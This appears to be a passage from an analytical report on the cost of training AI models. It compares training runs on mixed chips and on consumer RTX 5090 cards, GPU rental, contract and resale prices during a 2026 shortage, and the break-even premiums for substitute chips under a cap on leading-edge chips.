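The engineers then compared the training frameworks part by part. In the forward pass, they aligned the attention calculations, the ordinary layers and the router, which decides which experts process each token. They found discrepancies in tensor parallelism and an additional training objective, and errors in some communication operations. Once the forward pass matched, they could trace the remaining errors in the backward pass, particularly in the router's gradients.

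This work succeeded. Ling-Plus scored 82.3 on a general knowledge test using device A and 82.5 using device D, and it scored 78.8 on a mathematics test using either device. The differences on most other tests were similarly small.

Training a large mixture-of-experts model was also unstable because the training error sometimes jumped sharply, due to either a faulty chip or an unlucky combination of data and optimizer state. If the error stayed high, the router could start sending too many tokens to a few experts, and this imbalance tended to grow. Ant's system skipped the affected update and put the same text back into a later batch. If the error jumped again, the system lowered the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) for that step. The researchers report that the run was stable with these and other measures.

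In clusters of unequal machines, the faster ones also sit idle at each step until the slowest finishes. Ant used a method called EDiT, in which groups of chips train separately for a while and then combine their parameters. The groups can combine after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so the faster groups get more done. The researchers estimate that EDiT could raise training speed by up to 66%. Ant also built its own storage system, which halved the time to save a checkpoint in a job on 5,000 chips.

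### Puro-2B

Only the third account covers consumer cards. Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua trained Puro-2B on RTX 5090s and calculated the cost of each phase from the hours the cards spent training.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Days | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 |
| TFLOP/s per card | 238 | 192 |
| Cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |
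| Cost per 10^18 FLOP | 36 cents | 44 cents |

The whole run took 22,514 card-hours and cost about $6,900. At six operations per parameter per token, it needed 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP. That is an average of 207 TFLOP/s per card, which agrees with the measured speeds.

Each card could reach 238 TFLOP/s, above its BF16 peak of 209.5, because 72% of the arithmetic was in FP8, where the peak is 419. The researchers calculated MFU from a combined peak of 327 TFLOP/s, which weights each format by its share of the work. The 24 cards reached 73% of that peak and the 96 cards reached 59%. Both figures are high, but they apply to a small model whose training state fits on a few cards.

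In tests on a slightly smaller model, training with FP8 was 1.36 times as fast as with BF16, a gain smaller than the difference in peak speeds. The FP8 models were also slightly worse, and the researchers estimate that making up the difference would take about 2% more computation. After that adjustment, FP8 was effectively 1.34 times as fast, which would save about a quarter of the card-hours.

Each card ran slower in the 96-card cluster, which made the shorter schedule more expensive. If 24 cards had kept up their speed through the second phase, that phase would have taken 22.8 days and cost about $4,000. Using four times as many cards saved more than two weeks and added about $1,000, or 25%. That is a good trade for a model of this size, but the increase occurred on a cluster that was still tiny by frontier standards.

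The $6,900 covers only one clean run of the final recipe, and leaves out failed runs, experiments, data preparation and salaries. It also counts only hours of active training, so it assumes a goodput of 100%. The speeds depended on unsupported changes to Nvidia's driver. The researchers expect larger models or clusters to need a new way of dividing the memory and communication.

### Owned cards and rented chips

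The claim that the RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much computation per dollar is relative to the H200, which has the same speed as the H100 but more memory. Luo, Cui and colleagues put the RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour and the H200 at $4.00. The H200 has 4.7 times the peak speed but costs about 13 times as much, so the RTX 5090 provides much more peak computation per dollar at those prices.

But the two prices are different kinds of cost. The $4.00 is an August 2026 price from a public rental platform, and includes the provider's profit and the cost of hours when no one rents the chip. The $0.31 is the group's estimate of the cost of owning the card, with the hardware and electricity spread over five years. The researchers used ownership costs because Nvidia's license terms keep the card off most public rental platforms.

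A fair comparison uses ownership costs for both. At equal peak speed per dollar, an owned H200 would cost about $1.45 an hour. Patel and Nishball put an owned H100 slightly lower, at $1.42, and their figure includes running costs that the $0.31 does not.

The method behind the $0.31 gives an even lower figure for the H200. In August 2025 an H100 cost about $31,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Assuming the H200's extra memory adds 15%, an H200 would cost about $36,000, or 82 cents an hour over the 43,800 hours in five years. Electricity adds 14 cents, as in the earlier H100 example, for a total of 96 cents an hour.

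The next table shows the RTX 5090's computation per dollar relative to the H200's. The last two columns use the speeds from the Puro-2B run and assume 754 TFLOP/s for the H200, the speed Nvidia's engineers got from H100s in FP8 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

| H200's hourly cost | At peak speed | At the speed of 24 cards | At the speed of 96 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00, rented | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
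| $1.45, equal value at peak speed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $0.96, owned | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The 2.7-fold advantage disappears when both chips are owned. The RTX 5090 then provides about two-thirds as much peak computation per dollar as the H200. Its high MFU in the Puro-2B run is enough to match the H200 in effective computation per dollar on 24 cards, but not on 96. The H200's speed on a 2-billion-parameter model is uncertain, since small models are harder to run efficiently on a fast chip. If it were lower than 754 TFLOP/s, the RTX 5090 would compare somewhat better.

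The result also depends on purchase prices. An H200 would have to cost about $57,000, including its share of the server and network, for the two chips to have the same cost per FLOP at peak speed. A Chinese university might well face a price like that, or be unable to buy the chip at all. The Tsinghua group's own costs also look high. Its $0.31 an hour comes from $1,763 a month for an eight-card server, or about $106,000 over five years. Sun and colleagues priced a server with eight RTX 4090s at $30,000 in 2024. If a buyer could build an RTX 5090 server for $50,000, the hourly cost would fall to about $0.20, and the RTX 5090 would match the H200's cost per FLOP at peak speed.

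The original comparison is still useful to a laboratory that already owns RTX 5090s and would otherwise rent H200s. Some private providers also told the researchers that they charge rents close to the $0.31. A customer paying that price would have a real advantage over someone renting H200s at $4.00.

However, the $6,900 figure understates the cost for a laboratory starting from nothing. The 96 cards fill twelve servers, which cost about $1.27 million over five years at the group's own rate. The Puro-2B run used about 0.5% of the hours available in that time. An investment company provided the computing resources. If the cards were busy only half the time, each useful hour would cost about 56 cents. A laboratory that wanted only this model could rent H200s for about $25,000, assuming the speed in the table.

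The same mismatch affects the group's comparison with other small models. YuLan-Mini, a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on A800s, averaged 58.8 across fifteen tests, compared with 57.8 for Puro-2B. The group estimates that YuLan-Mini needed about 27,000 chip-hours, only 20% more than Puro-2B. But it puts YuLan-Mini's cost at $48,500, seven times Puro-2B's, mostly because it priced the A800s at a market rent of $1.79 an hour.

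Luo, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their RoundPipe tests by using hourly server prices for both the RTX 4090s and the A800s.

### Why the savings differ

All three groups saved money on hardware by spending more on engineering, and none included that labor in its headline figure. DeepSeek employed several dozen developers and regards their cost as small next to that of thousands of servers, which is plausible for a cluster of that size. At Nvidia's list price of $199,000 each, 1,250 DGX-A100s would have cost about $249 million, and DeepSeek's design would have saved about $150 million including the network. Forty developers at an illustrative salary of $150,000 a year would cost $24 million over the cluster's first four years.

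The savings were much smaller in the other two cases. Training on all 9 trillion tokens with the cheaper hardware instead of device D would have saved Ant 11.4 million yuan (about $1.7 million), enough to pay eleven such developers for a year. Tsinghua's run cost about $18,000 less than renting H200s, enough to pay one developer for about six weeks. Projects of this size need to reuse their software for many runs or share it. Ant and the Tsinghua group have both released parts of theirs, which lowers the cost of later projects.

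The savings also came from different places. DeepSeek kept a current chip and economized on everything around it, which worked well while its models were small and needed little communication. Ant switched to other chips, but their hourly prices already reflected most of their lower speed. The Tsinghua group avoided the high price of data-center chips but needed almost five cards to match the peak speed of one H200, and each card needs its share of a server and electricity.

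A cap on leading-edge chips would affect these methods differently. DeepSeek's method would make each server cheaper but would not provide more chips, since it still uses A100s, in their PCIe version. Ant and the Tsinghua group trained on chips that a cap might leave on the market.

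## What rental, resale and retail prices show

In 2026, demand for leading-edge chips exceeded supply by so much that the market resembled one under a cap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. If older chips and consumer cards were close substitutes for training, their rents should have risen until every chip offered about the same computation per dollar. That happened only in part, and one likely reason is that many customers wanted chips to run models, not train them.

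### Posted, contract and transaction prices

An H100 has several prices on the same day. Providers post an on-demand rate for hourly rental with no commitment and seldom change it, so in a shortage the rate can stay flat while the chips sell out. Most rentals by value happen under private contracts, which run from a few months to five years and often require a quarter of the payment in advance.

The two mid-October H100 figures from EconoTimes differ widely because they measure different things. The $2.74 index uses completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It gives larger rentals more weight and adjusts extreme prices. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, some of which perhaps nobody paid. The $2.74 index is the better guide to what training costs, although it leaves out the largest cloud companies.

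SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines the two approaches. Every hour, the index takes one price from each provider, gives the largest clouds more weight and excludes implausible jumps. For the H100, it also blends in a survey of contract prices. This makes the index stable but slow to reflect market changes. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the shortage was beginning and the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35.

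### Rents in 2026

In the first half of 2023, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. The price fell to between $1.45 and $1.95 by October 2025, then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026 as demand from AI agents and coding tools took up the spare capacity. By then, SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In October, most observers had expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its Blackwell chips.

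정 reports that the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 on September 7. Part of that rise was a brief spike. The transaction index was $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% from 30 days before, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September. By November 28 the H100 was at $2.95.

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures from the venture capital firm a16z showing that H200 rents were 143% higher in October than in January, and B200 rents 111% higher. Rents for the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card closely related to the RTX 5090, rose 73%, so the shortage reached beyond data-center chips.

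### Conflicting reports in late November

Several reports at the end of November said that rents were falling. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5, or 23% below the market rate. On Ornn's index, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 9% since early November.

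The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Its newsletter *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, summarizes The Information's reporting, including price drops of 30 to 40% within weeks on some long-term leases.

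Other figures, however, show prices rising. EconoTimes reported that prices rose 2% for the H100, 5% for the B200 and 15% for the H200 in the week to November 28. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) puts Ornn's B200 rental price at $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. On December 3, 24 of the 82 listings on the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* were at least 20% below their 90-day median, but most had not fallen that far.

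Much of the conflict comes from differences in rental length. The indexes mainly track prices for chips that customers can use now, while the price of a multi-year lease also depends on how many chips will exist later. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia could also send more of those chips to American customers. The indexes also have incomplete coverage, since Faisal points out that their data comes mostly from neoclouds.

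In early December, an H100 rents for a little under $3 and a B200 for about $9. The B200 price is below its November peak but still about 40% higher than in early September, and multi-year rental prices are falling. Rents may fall further. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI output dropped during the year even as rents rose, and that growth in customers' spending slowed.

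### Rent per peak FLOP

The next table divides each chip's rent by its peak dense BF16 speed to show which chips carry the highest premium. It uses 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200 and B300 in ordinary servers. The September rents are from Ornn, and the November rents are from EconoTimes, which doesn't name the index they come from.

| Chip | Rent, September 7 | Per 10^18 peak FLOP | Rent, November 28 | Per 10^18 peak FLOP |
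|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 92 cents | $2.95 | 83 cents |
| H200 | $4.56 | 128 cents | $6.88 | 193 cents |
| B200 | $6.75 | 83 cents | $9.52 | 118 cents |
| B300 | not given | not given | $10.85 | 134 cents |

In September, the rental prices of the B200 and the H100 per peak FLOP were within 10% of each other, roughly as one would expect if buyers saw the chips as interchangeable. By late November, the B200 cost 42% more per peak FLOP than the H100. The B200's rent had risen by 41% and the H200's by 51%, while the H100's had fallen by 10%. At those prices, the H100 was the cheapest of the four chips for BF16 training, unless a newer chip had a much higher MFU.

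The H200 is the clearest sign that buyers were paying for something other than arithmetic. It has the same BF16 speed as the H100, but in November it rented for 2.3 times as much. Its memory is faster and larger, at 141 gigabytes instead of 80. A model generating text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so faster memory speeds it up more than extra arithmetic does. Larger memory also lets a chip serve more users at once.

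In both months, rental prices tracked memory capacity more closely than peak FLOP. In November, the most expensive chip cost 2.3 times as much as the cheapest per peak FLOP, but only 1.3 times as much per gigabyte of memory. In September, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.3. With only three or four chips, this is weak evidence, but it fits SemiAnalysis' observation that large mixture-of-experts models run best on GB300 racks, while the H100 can still be the best value for training. Rental prices reflect every use of a chip, so a high price doesn't show that the chip is good value for training.

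### A100 rents

An A100 has 32% of the H100's BF16 speed, so at the late-November H100 rent of $2.95 an hour, an A100 would have to rent for 93 cents an hour to match the H100's cost per peak FLOP. The Puro-2B paper uses market rents of $1.79 an hour for the A800 and $4.00 for the H200, or 159 and 112 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP. The A800 servers in the RoundPipe tests cost $1.02 per chip-hour, or 91 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP.

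Rental marketplaces list much lower prices. On November 14, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed a PCIe A800 at 47 cents an hour and a PCIe A100 at 53 cents, about half the H100's price per peak FLOP. But there were only two A800 offers, and the cheapest A100 listing had doubled in price within a week. The lowest listings are even less reliable. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed an H100 for as little as 16 cents an hour, barely more than its electricity costs. Someone with a small job may find a bargain, but a company that needs hundreds of A100s with NVLink will probably pay more per peak FLOP than for H100s.

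Demand for running models would explain why A100s stay expensive. The H100 does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but reads its memory only about 1.6 times as fast, so the A100 falls less far behind when generating text. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the rental cost per million tokens generated on a chip that is always busy. For a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the cost is 28 cents on an A100 and 26 cents on an H100. For a sparse model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, it is 12 cents on an A100 and 27 cents on an H100. The dense A100 figure is itself an estimate, and the sparse figures combine tests with different software, which may account for part of the A100's lead.

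If rents settle where the cost per token is similar across chips, the A100 will look expensive per FLOP. Customers did turn to older chips in the shortage. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% while the number listed grew by 13%, so about 37% more A100s were in use on the services Ornn tracks. Their rent rose by only 20%, because the extra supply kept it from rising as steeply as the H200's. Ornn doesn't establish which uses caused the increase in rentals.

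### Small jobs and consumer cards

Small customers often pay more for the same chip. Before its price cut, SpaceX charged them about $15 an hour for Blackwell chips, while Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. A customer who needs one chip for a weekend may accept a higher price per FLOP because the total bill is small. An A100, for example, is cheaper by the hour than an H100 even when it costs more per FLOP.

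Consumer cards have stayed cheap despite the shortage. In October, RunPod rented an RTX 4090 for 33 cents an hour, or 56 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP. That was 28% less than the 77 cents for an H100 at that month's transaction price. If customers considered the two equally useful, they would rent RTX 4090s until the gap closed. The discount roughly measures how much less the average customer will pay for a card with slow links and small memory, but it may not reflect the card's value to someone training a model that fits on a few cards.

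### Contract length

Longer contracts usually cost less per hour, but the discount varies widely between chips. The next table shows Ornn's estimates from August and September 2026 of each contract's hourly price as a share of the hourly price of a one-month contract. No seller has to honor these estimates.

| Chip | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 84% | 80% |
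| H100 | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| H200 | 80% | 51% | 44% |
| B200 | 98% | 69% | 54% |
| B300 | 81% | 61% | 54% |

The five-year discounts reduce the September rents to about $1.96 for the H100, $1.99 for the H200 and $3.63 for the B200. The H200 was 39% more expensive than the H100 for immediate use, but this premium almost disappears on a five-year contract. Customers were mostly paying to get the larger memory right away. The B200 becomes the best value of the three on a long contract, at 45 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP, compared with 55 for the H100. The A100 gets the smallest discount, so a long commitment makes it a worse deal relative to newer chips.

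The A100's figures also bear on how long old chips stay useful. If the five-year price is the average of what each year is worth, the price for years four and five follows from the table:

> price in years 4 and 5 = (5 × five-year price − 3 × three-year price) ÷ 2

For the A100, whose design will be about ten or eleven years old by then, this comes to 74% of the one-month price. The figure is 47% for the H100 and 31% for the B200. Ornn's analysts evidently expect newer chips to lose most of their current scarcity premium and A100s to lose little.

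The largest AI laboratories pay even less than these estimates suggest. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data-center contracts by annual revenue per megawatt. The cloud company CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt on three- to six-month contracts, while five-year contracts in the sample earned $9.7 to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis puts about 480 GB300s in a megawatt. If all the contracts were for GB300s, the short ones would cost about $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones $2.30 to $4.45.

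At the long-contract price, a GB300 costs 26 to 49 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP in BF16, which is less than a rented RTX 4090 costs for the same peak compute. A laboratory with such a contract would save nothing by moving to consumer cards, even at equal MFU, but a startup that has to rent GB300s by the month might save a lot. The conversion from contract prices is rough, because the contracts cover different hardware and services, and some may date from before the shortage.

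### Rents compared with the cost of ownership

Renting a chip now costs far more than owning it. At Patel and Nishball's 2025 prices, owning an H100 costs $1.42 an hour, and owning a GB200, which has nearly the same processor as the B200, costs about $2.27. An H100 rents for $2.95 an hour, about twice its cost of ownership, and a B200 rents for $8.92, almost four times the GB200's. 中财网 reports that a cloud company can recover the price of its chips in about nine months. Nine months of continuous rental at $8.92 an hour brings in $58,600, slightly more than the 2025 price of a GB200 with its share of the rack and network, which was $54,000.

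Part of the gap between rents and ownership costs comes from higher server prices. In early 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were heading toward five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs rose, and that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. This reduced the supply of chips for rent and pushed rents up further.

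### Used chips and new cards

Public prices for used data-center chips are much scarcer than rents. An organized market is only just forming, as SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports. In the meantime, a buyer can estimate what a used chip is worth from the rent it could earn. With an annual interest rate r and n years of remaining use:

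> value = (rent × share of hours rented − running cost) × 8,760 × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

The table below applies this to the A100, including its share of the server and network. It assumes three more years of use, no resale value, 10% interest, 90% occupancy and running costs of 40 cents an hour.

| A100 rent | Value of chip and server share |
|---|---|
| $1.79 | $26,400 |
| $1.02 | $11,300 |
| $0.53 | $1,800 |

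Running costs stay the same when the rent falls, so the chip's value drops much faster than the rent. At $1.79 an hour, a six-year-old A100 would be worth slightly more than the $25,000 per chip that Nvidia's A100 server cost new. At the cheapest marketplace rent, it would hardly be worth installing. A buyer with spare space and power in an existing building could pay more in every case. A modest rise in rents would make owners want much more for their chips, so a laboratory should be cautious about expecting A100 prices to stay low under a cap.

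华商网 reports that used V100s with more memory sell for about $200 more, because sets of four joined by NVLink can run medium-sized language models. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory and the same arithmetic speed, so the extra $200 pays only for memory. The V100 has no BF16 circuits, and training on it in FP16 takes more care, so it is less attractive for training than for running models.

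Buyers of new consumer cards also have to pay for the rest of the server, and the memory shortage has raised that cost. RoundPipe needs about 1.4 terabytes of server memory for a 70-billion-parameter model. If DDR5 used to cost $4 a gigabyte (an illustrative figure), that memory would have cost $5,600. At five times that price it would cost $28,000, almost as much as the $30,000 that Sun and colleagues gave as the price of an entire server with eight RTX 4090s in 2024. The same $22,400 increase would add only 12% to the price of a $190,000 H100 server. The shortage therefore raises costs proportionally more for consumer cards than for leading-edge chips in jobs where the consumer cards depend on server memory.

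RTX 4090 rents leave little room for such an increase. At 33 cents an hour, with 15 cents of that going to electricity and the building and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives about $3,200 for a card and its share of the server, compared with the 2024 price of $3,750. At these rents, buying new servers to rent out would lose money unless the owner had cheap space or could keep the cards in use for more than three years.

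### Restricted chips in China

China provides a second test of scarcity, since US export controls have kept the best chips off the open market there for years. Ant's costs from early 2025 give one estimate of the premium. Ant put device D, whose specifications match the H100's, at 27.5 yuan an hour, or about $3.80 at the time. In SemiAnalysis' data for the first quarter of 2025, one-year H100 contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10 an hour and on-demand rentals cost $2.70 to $3.00. Ant's figure was about twice the contract price and roughly a third above the on-demand price. Some of the difference could come from taxes or what Ant included in the hourly cost.

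A more recent case suggests a higher premium for the newest hardware. Chinese filings described by EconoTimes in November 2026 list a single GB300 rack in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. A GB200 rack cost about $3.1 million in 2025, and Epoch AI puts the GB300 10 to 20% higher, so the loan was roughly four times the rack's ordinary price. However, a loan amount is not a sale price, and the lender may have relied on other assets or on the rack's future rent.

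Chinese customers also use a wider mix of hardware. SMM (2026), a price-reporting company in Shanghai, launched a daily rental index in September that converts the H100, A100, H20, RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B into H100 equivalents. It did so because China's rental market now offers all of these chips at widely differing prices. The RTX 4090's inclusion shows that scarcity can bring consumer cards into the commercial rental market, but the index covers all uses and doesn't show how many of the cards train large models.

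## The price premium at which each substitute becomes worth buying

A GB200 provides more training per dollar than an H100 for a company that owns its chips, but less for one that rents by the hour at late-November rents. The price at which a substitute becomes worth buying therefore depends on how the buyer pays. For older chips and consumer cards, it also depends heavily on the size of the model being trained.

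### From cost per FLOP to a price premium

If a cap raises the hourly cost of a leading-edge chip by 50%, each effective FLOP also costs 50% more, because the chip's speed hasn't changed. The substitute breaks even when the two costs per effective FLOP are equal:

> break-even premium = (substitute's cost per effective FLOP ÷ leading-edge chip's cost per effective FLOP) − 1

If the substitute costs 90 cents per 10^18 effective FLOP and the leading-edge chip costs 60 cents, the premium is 50%.

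This version suits a customer who rents, since the rent covers everything. A company that buys chips has other costs that a cap wouldn't raise, such as the building and electricity. If the chip accounts for a share s of the all-in cost, including the interest on its price, then a rise of x in the chip's price raises the all-in cost by only s × x. The chip's own price therefore has to rise further:

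> premium on the chip's price = premium on the all-in cost ÷ chip's share of the all-in cost

With a share of 60%, a 50% rise in all-in cost needs an 83% rise in the chip's price.

The chip's price is probably 50% to 60% of the hourly cost of a GB200. With its share of the rack and network, the chip costs $54,000, which makes up a little under 80% of the hourly cost. Epoch AI's price range for the chip alone is 61% to 78% of that $54,000. The conversions below use a share of 60%. A lower share would raise the required chip prices.

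### Correcting the premium in stages

Dividing the GB300's Epoch AI score by each substitute's gives a first estimate of the premium on the GB300 at which that substitute becomes worth buying: about 130% for a new H100, 260% for an A100 at its 2023 price and 630% for an H20. These figures compare bare chips at their peak ratings.

The next table corrects the estimate for a frontier training run one step at a time. Each row includes the corrections from the rows above it.

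| Correction | H100 | A100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores, against a GB300) | 133% | 258% | not scored |
| Same BF16 format (against a GB200) | 76% | 171% | −36% |
| Current retail price | no reliable price | no reliable price | 60 to 200% |
| Server, network and power | 58% | 225% | 140 to 230% |
| MFU and goodput | 45 to 65% | 190 to 270% | 220 to 740% |
| Hourly rents in place of ownership costs | −35 to −25% | −30 to +55% | no market at this scale |

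**Number format.** The GB300's extra FP4 speed doesn't help BF16 training, so the GB200, which is cheaper and has better-documented costs, is the better benchmark for the remaining steps. The H20's premium falls to 450% at this step. Based on Ant Group's hourly costs, a chip with the H20's specifications costs only 1.38 times as much per peak FLOP as the H100. That would lower the H20's premium to about 120% after the H100's corrections for server, network and power.

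The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, which made it cheaper per peak FLOP than any Nvidia data-center chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that the cheapest US listing was above $5,000 in September. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found resellers asking up to $9,500. At $5,000, the card costs 60% more per peak FLOP than a GB200, counting only the chips.

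**Server, network and power.** The H100's premium falls at this step because the rack and network add proportionally more to the GB200's cost. Patel and Nishball put ownership costs at $1.42 an hour for the H100 and $2.27 for the GB200, which gives a premium of 58%. A newer survey, in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, gives costs of $1.17 and $1.86 for a large cloud company in July 2026. Both are about 18% lower, so the premium is almost the same, at 59%.

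The A100's premium rises instead. Sun and colleagues priced an A100 server at $18,750 per chip, and a network like the one in DeepSeek's DGX comparison would add 21%. Including power and a building, each chip costs about 92 cents an hour over a four-year life.

Each RTX 5090 needs a share of a server (about $2,150, based on the 2024 price of an RTX 4090 server without its cards) and a network, assumed here to cost $1,500 per card. The total is 46 to 62 cents an hour. Electricity and a new building account for 15 cents of this, or 20 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP. A GB200 costs 25 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP with everything included. So even if RTX 5090s were free, a laboratory that had to build a data center for them would save little or nothing after paying for servers.

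Correcting for MFU and goodput hardly changes the estimates for the H100 and A100, which can both train large models at around 40% MFU. It can more than double the RTX 5090's cost, because the card's slow links would probably limit it to 20 to 30% MFU and the large number of cards could reduce goodput to 70%.

At late-November hourly rents, an H100 cost 29% less per peak FLOP than a B200. An A100 cost between 23% less and 36% more than a B200, depending on the provider. On a five-year contract at September prices, however, an H100 cost 23% more per peak FLOP than a B200, because the discount for a long commitment was larger for the B200.

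Using current prices is the largest correction for all three substitutes. The shortage made the H100 and A100 more competitive because rents for newer chips rose faster than theirs. But it also raised the RTX 5090's retail price to between 2.5 and almost 5 times its launch price, making it less competitive for anyone buying cards now.

### Premiums for a small model and a frontier run

The small job is training a 2-billion-parameter model like Puro-2B. The large job is the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier calculations. The next table lists the inputs, all for BF16 training. An "m" marks a market price or a measured speed, and an "a" marks an assumption or a calculation that depends on one.

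| Chip | Owned, per hour | Rented, per hour | MFU, 2B model | MFU, frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (B200 if rented) | $2.27 (a) | $9.52 (m) | 40% (a) | 40% (a) |
| H100 | $1.42 (a) | $2.95 (m) | 36–44% (a) | 38–43% (m) |
| A100 | $0.78–0.92 (a) | $1.02–1.79 (m) | 52–67% (m) | 35–45% (a) |
| RTX 4090 | $0.25–0.33 (a) | $0.33 (m) | 54–66% (m) | 20–30% (a) |
| RTX 5090 | $0.41–0.57 (a) | $0.31–0.57 (a) | 67–84% (m) | 20–30% (a) |

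The ownership costs all depend on an assumed lifetime and interest rate. The A100's lower cost excludes networking and applies to the small job. The consumer cards' costs also exclude networking, so the estimates for the frontier run add 5 cents an hour for it. Recent purchase prices for the RTX 4090 are hard to find, so its range runs from its cost at 2024 server prices to its current rent. The RTX 5090's lowest rent is the Tsinghua group's estimate of 31 cents an hour, which some private providers said in August that they roughly matched. The estimates assume the same goodput for every chip, except in the frontier run, where the consumer cards' range extends down to 70%, compared with 90% for the GB200.

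The A100's MFU on small models comes from two measurements. Luo, Cui and colleagues cite 52% for YuLan-Mini, a 2.4-billion-parameter model, and Sun and colleagues' test gives 67% once corrected for their overcounting of attention. The RTX 5090's range is based on Puro-2B's speeds, converted to BF16 by removing the measured gain from FP8.

The GB200's MFU on a small model is the least certain input. Nvidia's engineers reached 54% on H100s, but with models of 70 billion parameters or more. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, took 221,184 H100-hours to train on about 11 trillion tokens, according to Luo, Cui and colleagues. At six operations per parameter per token, its throughput was about 250 TFLOP/s per chip, or 25% MFU, counting any time lost to failures. The assumed 40% is between these two figures.

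With these inputs, the premiums are:

| Substitute | 2B model, owned | 2B model, rented by the hour | Frontier run, owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 45 to 75% | −35 to −20% | 45 to 65% |
| A100 | 65 to 110% | −55 to +5% | 190 to 270% |
| RTX 4090 | 0 to 65% | −70 to −65% | 170 to 560% |
| RTX 5090 | 0 to 75% | −85 to −60% | 220 to 740% |

(All premiums are on the all-in cost or the rent. For the rise in the chip's own price, divide the owned figures by 0.6.)

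The ranges vary only the substitutes' inputs. If the GB200 reached just 25% MFU on the small model, as SmolLM3's H100s did, an owned RTX 5090 would have a premium of −35 to +10%; at 54% MFU, the premium would be 40 to 140%. Owned consumer cards and owned GB200s are therefore too close to rank without testing both on the same small model.

For the frontier run, the H100 is the nearest substitute by a wide margin. At the midpoint of the H100's range, a GB200 that now costs about $37,000 would have to sell for roughly $70,000 before H100s at their ordinary price became the better buy. A100s would break even only if the GB200 sold for more than $150,000.

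Training in FP8 instead of BF16 would raise the premium most for the A100, which can't use FP8. Nvidia's H100s trained large models about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If FP8 makes a GB200 1.5 times as fast, the premium at which A100s become worth buying rises to between 330 and 460% for the frontier run. FP8 made the RTX 5090 1.36 times as fast in the Puro-2B tests, so its premiums would rise by much less.

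Existing owners and new buyers face different premiums. A laboratory that bought RTX 5090s at the launch price has a cost of about 30 cents an hour and a premium of −25 to −5% for the small model. A university that buys cards now but already has a suitable machine room avoids about 10 cents an hour of building costs, so its premium is −25 to +45%. The laboratory's cards are worthwhile without a cap, but the university's may be worthwhile only with one, depending on what it pays for them and how efficiently they run.

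### Barriers other than price

A negative premium means that the substitute is already cheaper per effective FLOP. If a customer still rents B200s for a job that RTX 5090s could do at a third of the cost, something other than price is holding them back, so a further rise in the B200's price may not make them switch.

Nvidia's license terms are one obstacle to using consumer cards in data centers. Its driver license allows GeForce software, which includes the drivers for RTX cards, only on hardware the customer owns, and excludes data centers. It also forbids using the software to provide commercial hosting services. The license restricts the driver rather than the card, but the card can't do much without its driver. An Nvidia license for GeForce software makes an exception for blockchain processing, so the ban isn't there because the cards are technically unable to run in a data center.

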